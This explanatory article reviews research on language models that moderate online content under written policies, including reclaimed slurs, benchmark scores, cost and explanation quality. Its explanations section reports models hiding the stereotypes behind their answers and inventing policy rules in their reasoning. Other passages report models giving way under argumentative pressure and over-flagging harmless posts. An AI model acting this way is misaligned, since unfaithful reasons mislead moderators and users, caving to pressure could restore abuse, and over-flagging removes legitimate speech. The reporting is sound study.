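OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, and that the model's reasoning takes too much time and computing power to run on everything a large platform publishes. For some topics, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose the content that its Safety Reasoner examines. Kath and colleagues describe a similar arrangement across the industry, in which language models handle the doubtful cases. But if a site uses a toxicity detector for the first step, politely worded abuse may score too low to reach the language model.

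OpenAI doesn't seem to have released a successor by early December 2026, but in March it published *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), which introduces ready-written policies for the model. Other developers have released newer systems. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) presents a small model that accepts a custom policy and has both a fast mode and a reasoning mode. *LPG* (2026) describes a model that answers "safe" or lists the numbers of the broken rules, which takes far fewer words than a full explanation.

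### One greeting under three policies

The same comment can correctly get opposite verdicts under different policies. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) gave language models two policies for hate speech. The permissive one prohibits only explicit dehumanisation of protected groups and allows slurs used without that intent. The strict one prohibits any slur regardless of intent and requires removal in doubtful cases.

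A forum with many LGBTQ members might prefer a third policy, such as this invented one:

1. Remove comments that attack or demean people because of a protected characteristic.
2. Allow a slur if the comment shows that the writer belongs to the group and uses the word in a friendly or proud way.
3. If a comment contains a slur and neither rule clearly applies, send it to a moderator.

The table shows the verdicts that a model should reach on three invented comments.

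| Comment | Permissive | Strict | Three rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning, queers! Your favourite lesbian is bringing the banner to Pride. | Allow | Remove | Allow (rule 2) |
| Morning, queers! | Allow | Remove | Moderator (rule 3) |
| Morning, queers. Stay out of our park. | Allow | Remove | Remove (rule 1) |

A good explanation for the first comment would be that the writer calls herself a lesbian and greets friends before a Pride march, so rule 2 applies. A moderator can check each part of this explanation against the comment.

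The second comment still doesn't show who wrote it. No policy can supply that information, but rule 3 at least covers cases where it is missing. The moderator may recognise the author as a regular member of the forum. A model would reach these verdicts if it applied the rules correctly, but real models often don't.

### Better results than fixed detectors

In *Classification is a RAG problem*, Willats, Pennington and colleagues (2025) tested a system that divides a long policy into passages, finds those relevant to a comment, and gives them to a language model. The model returns a verdict, the type of hate, the target and a short explanation. For "Muslims belong in a zoo", the explanation is that the sentence compares a protected group to animals, which the policy defines as dehumanisation. The researchers work for Contextual AI, which sells the technology.

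The researchers used the HateCheck sentences and added hostile and harmless sentences about three groups that hate-speech rules often leave out: Trump voters, homeless people and furries (fans of human-like animal characters). They included these groups in their own system's policy but couldn't do the same for the other services. The table gives F1 scores.

| System | HateCheck | Three added groups |
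|---|---|---|
| Retrieval system | 0.988 | 0.972 |
| OpenAI, hate categories | 0.996 | 0.923 |
| OpenAI, all categories | 0.925 | 0.968 |
| Llama Guard 3, hate category | 0.887 | 0.420 |
| Perspective, identity attack | 0.851 | 0.143 |

OpenAI's endpoint did about as well as the retrieval system, depending on which categories the researchers counted. The clearer advantage of the written policy was that the researchers could edit it to remove protection from a group as well as to add it. When they took Trump voters off the list of protected groups, the system correctly allowed 97 percent of the sentences about them.

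However, changing one group's protection also affected another's. The system originally caught 94 percent of the hostile sentences about Trump voters. After the researchers removed furries from the list, it caught only 86 percent, although the policy still protected Trump voters. A site that edits one rule therefore needs to retest the others. The study didn't evaluate the explanations.

Language models did much better than Perspective on posts full of community slang. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome*, studied fans of otome games, romance games played mostly by women. Two experienced players labelled 4,308 posts from Reddit and the Chinese platform Weibo using Jigsaw's published definition of toxicity, plus a rule that harsh criticism of a game wasn't toxic unless it also insulted, threatened or harassed someone. The table gives F1 scores.

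| Detector | Weibo | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.15 | 0.08 |

DeepSeek-V3 has a large lead on Weibo, even though the researchers set Perspective's thresholds to the values that worked best on these same posts. But the language models had five examples in their instructions, and the choice of model mattered as much as the type of system. On Reddit, GPT-4o caught only 10 percent of the toxic posts and did worse than Perspective, while its smaller version did best. The Reddit scores are less certain because few of the posts were toxic.

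*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested models with a real platform's full policy, which neither of the studies above did. It used posts from the social network Bluesky and about 3,000 words of rules. The rules cover sexual and violent images as well as rudeness, threats and intolerance, so the results cover more than abuse. The table shows results for 1,000 random posts.

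| System | Unsafe posts caught | Flagged posts that were unsafe | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky's own moderation | 12% | 100% | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3.5 | 67% | 55% | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 | 67% | 42% | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 | 58% | 31% | 0.41 |
| Llama 4 | 83% | 30% | 0.44 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 50% | 16% | 0.24 |
| Shieldstral | 96% | 7% | 0.13 |

The general models found far more unsafe posts than Bluesky's moderation, which combines software and people, but they also flagged many harmless ones. The researchers judged only about 27 of the 1,000 posts unsafe, so each of those 27 changes the figures in the first column by about four percentage points.

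When the models got only a short definition of each category, they flagged too many posts. Adding detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts they flagged and raised F1 by up to 25 percent. The two models built for safety work, Llama Guard 4 and Shieldstral, did worse than the general models they came from. Llama Guard 4's score rose from 0.14 to 0.24 when it got Bluesky's policy instead of its own categories, but Llama 4 scored 0.44 with the same policy. Extra safety training may have made Llama Guard 4 less able to apply rules other than its own.

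### Reclaimed slurs and community judgment

Chance and Chang tested whether the new systems handle reclaimed slurs better than Perspective. They used 300 posts from the IYKYK collection, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, a homophobic slur (the f-word) and a sexist one (the b-word). At least five members of the relevant community had labelled the slur in each post as reclaimed or derogatory, and the researchers used the majority label.

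They compared four general models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and a model trained on the WildChat conversations) with four moderation systems (OpenAI's endpoint, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard), and included Perspective as a baseline. The audit has five layers.

| Layer | What the researchers examined | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Where reclaimed slurs fall under each system's rules | The rules are often silent or ambiguous |
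| Decision | Whether verdicts match the community's | Agreement is close to chance |
| Reasoning | The words models use to justify verdicts | Models describe harm in more detail than pride or solidarity |
| Disparity | Differences between slurs | Results are worst for the n-word |
| Steering | The effect of adding definitions to the prompt | Some models improve and others get worse |

No system reliably agreed with the community. Kappa ranged from −0.10 (worse than chance) to 0.30 across all three slurs. About 59 percent of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only two systems did better, and only with the added definitions. For the n-word, nearly every kappa was negative, and the best was 0.04.

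Even with a suitable policy, a model could still reach the wrong verdict. Llama Guard 3's hate category covers text that demeans or dehumanises people, which a friendly greeting doesn't do. Yet the model flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and the f-word at high rates, usually under that category. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post, but its developers built it to detect harmful requests to chatbots, so this was an unusual task for it.

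Some of the disagreement may come from the test itself. The researchers asked community members to suppose that the author of each post belonged to the group, but didn't include that assumption in the basic prompt for the language models. They also counted a post as derogatory if the community members chose "neither" of two kinds of reclamation, which could include posts that quoted or discussed a slur without insulting anyone.

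All the language models in the audit are also old. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 date from 2024, while OpenAI now uses GPT-6.2 Astra in its programming examples. Newer models may recognize more of the cues in a post, but they have the same problem when the text gives no clue to who wrote it.

### What the definitions changed

For the steering test, Chance and Chang wrote a longer prompt that defined reclaimed and derogatory use. F1 rose by between 0.11 and 0.27 for GPT-4o, Gemma 2, ShieldGemma and the system they list as OpenAI's endpoint. It fell for Llama 3.1 and the WildChat model, whose changed verdicts were more often wrong than right.

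ShieldGemma's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64 when the researchers added a sentence to its policy stating that reclaimed language is not a violation. The better score may not mean better judgment, because the added sentence worked much like a higher threshold for flagging posts. The average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but it also fell by 0.06 for derogatory ones. For posts with the n-word, the two drops were almost equal (0.13 and 0.15).

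Adding definitions to the prompt also changed the models' explanations. The explanations had mentioned details such as emoji, hashtags or a playful tone, but now repeated the prompt's vocabulary, including "identity", "pride" and "camaraderie", for all three slurs. "Reclamatory" even became the most characteristic term in explanations of why uses of the n-word were derogatory. A model can write that a post shows no reclamatory intent without pointing to anything in the post.

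Chance and Chang conclude that definitions change how models justify a decision more than how they make it. The evidence that definitions change the justifications is stronger than the evidence for the comparison, because word frequencies and F1 have no common scale and an F1 gain of 0.27 reflects a substantial change in decisions. The longer prompt also told the models to assume that the author belonged to the group, so the gain may have come from that instruction rather than the definitions.

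The paper is probably wrong to report that OpenAI's moderation endpoint wrote labels and explanations when prompted. The endpoint's documented output has no field for text, only flags, scores and the type of input that triggered each category. Developers can request moderation scores together with a chat model's reply, and the explanations probably came from such a model. It may have been GPT-4o, since the paper reports that GPT-4o and the endpoint behaved alike and shared a base model. If so, the labels and steering results listed for the endpoint aren't evidence about it.

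The researchers also found that the endpoint often gave reclaimed posts high scores for harassment and hate but scored many derogatory uses of the b-word near zero.

### Whether the written reasons are any good

An explanation can be poor even when the verdict is right. For *Is Explanation All You Need?* (2024), Di Bonaventura, Siciliani and colleagues asked 15 AI researchers how useful and trustworthy they expected model-written explanations of abuse to be. After the participants read explanations for a sample of 70 texts, their ratings fell by 48 percent for usefulness and 64 percent for trustworthiness. They complained most often about faulty logic and vagueness, and two mentioned cultural bias such as stereotypes.

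The models were small and are now old, so current ones would probably do better. Participants also rejected 39 percent of the reference explanations, which the researchers had built from human annotations, so a good explanation was hard to define. Most wanted an explanation that made sense to a person, and only 20 percent wanted one that reflected the model's reasoning.

Some explanations contradict the label they accompany. *SMARTER* (2025) gives an example where a Llama model explained that a post demeaned gay people and met the definition of hate speech, then labelled it "Normal". A program can catch many such contradictions by checking whether the explanation supports the label. It is harder to detect an explanation that supports the label but does not reflect how the model reached it.

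*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Turpin and colleagues in which models gave answers based on stereotypes and justified them without mentioning the stereotypes. According to *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), later work found that reasoning models also often did not mention hints that had clearly changed their answers. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) therefore argues that a plausible rationale is evidence only that a model can write rationales.

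A model's reasoning can also cite rules that aren't in the policy. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning may contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy it was given. A moderator can catch this by comparing the reason with the policy, but the person who wrote the post can't if they see only the reason.

Choosing the right rule is difficult too. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026), models had to decide whether a Reddit comment broke a community's rules and, if so, which one. Always answering "no rule broken" scored 50 percent.

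| Method (model: Jev-compact) | Right rule named for violations | Harmless comments passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rules in the prompt | 43.9% | 63.2% | 53.6% |
| Only retrieved rules | 28.7% | 87.6% | 58.2% |

Retrieval raised the average because the model flagged fewer harmless comments, but it also named the right rule for fewer of the violations. A site that tells commenters which rule they broke would give many of them the wrong rule or none.

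Sometimes more than one rule fits a post. On a crude post that insulted Christ, Majumdar and colleagues found that Gemma 4 cited intolerance and Qwen 3.5 cited rudeness. When two of the researchers reviewed the models' disagreements, they often disagreed about which model had made the better decision (kappa 0.27) or had chosen the better support from the policy (0.25). Two people who write the same kind of post could therefore get different reasons, though neither reason is necessarily wrong.

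*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) points out that an explanation can be faithful to the rules and still fail to tell a person how to change the outcome. Suppose a comment contains both a banned slur and someone's phone number, and either is enough for removal. If the site mentions only the slur, the author can delete it and still have the comment removed for the phone number. A useful explanation would have to list every violation.

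### Stability, speed and price

Policy-prompted models can also change their verdicts when nothing relevant has changed. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on tasks such as judging toxicity. The researchers chose texts on which models were likely to be uncertain. Repeating a question, adding a random string to the instructions or reversing the order of two arguments changed 2 to 9 percent of verdicts, depending on the model.

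Arguing with the models had a much larger effect. The models reversed 69 percent of their yes-or-no verdicts on ToxiGen statements when another language model challenged them for up to ten turns. Across the tasks with known answers, pressure moved verdicts away from the correct answer more often than towards it. If a site lets a model handle appeals, a persistent harasser might talk it into restoring abuse. The site could limit this risk by sending each appeal to a moderator or to a copy of the model that doesn't see the earlier argument.

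Cost is another obstacle, especially for sites used to Perspective's free service. Majumdar and colleagues paid between $26 and $49 to have Gemini judge 4,000 posts, with the full policy costing the most. At that higher price, about 1.2 cents per post, judging the New York Times's 11,000 comments a day in 2017 would cost about $135 a day. Judging the roughly 51 million English tweets posted on a day in 2022 would cost more than $600,000. Comments without images should be cheaper, and a site can avoid the fee by running an open model itself. In the same study, Gemma 4 judged about 49 posts a minute with the full policy, so it could judge the newspaper's daily comments in under four hours. The larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard needs only one graphics processor, but it must be a data-centre model.

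Smaller systems avoid much of this computation by not writing out a reason. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that reads the category descriptions along with the text and picks the labels in a single step. It has 0.3 billion parameters, compared with 7 to 27 billion in the guard models that generate text. A site could use it to screen every comment and keep the slower models for comments that need an explanation.

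A site that uses a policy-prompted model can change its rules in minutes, but this makes old decisions harder to reconstruct. The verdict depends on the policy, the surrounding instructions and the model version, so the site must store all three to explain a removal months later. This is easier with a downloaded model such as gpt-oss-safeguard than with OpenAI's moderation endpoint. OpenAI warns that customers may have to adjust their thresholds when it upgrades the endpoint.
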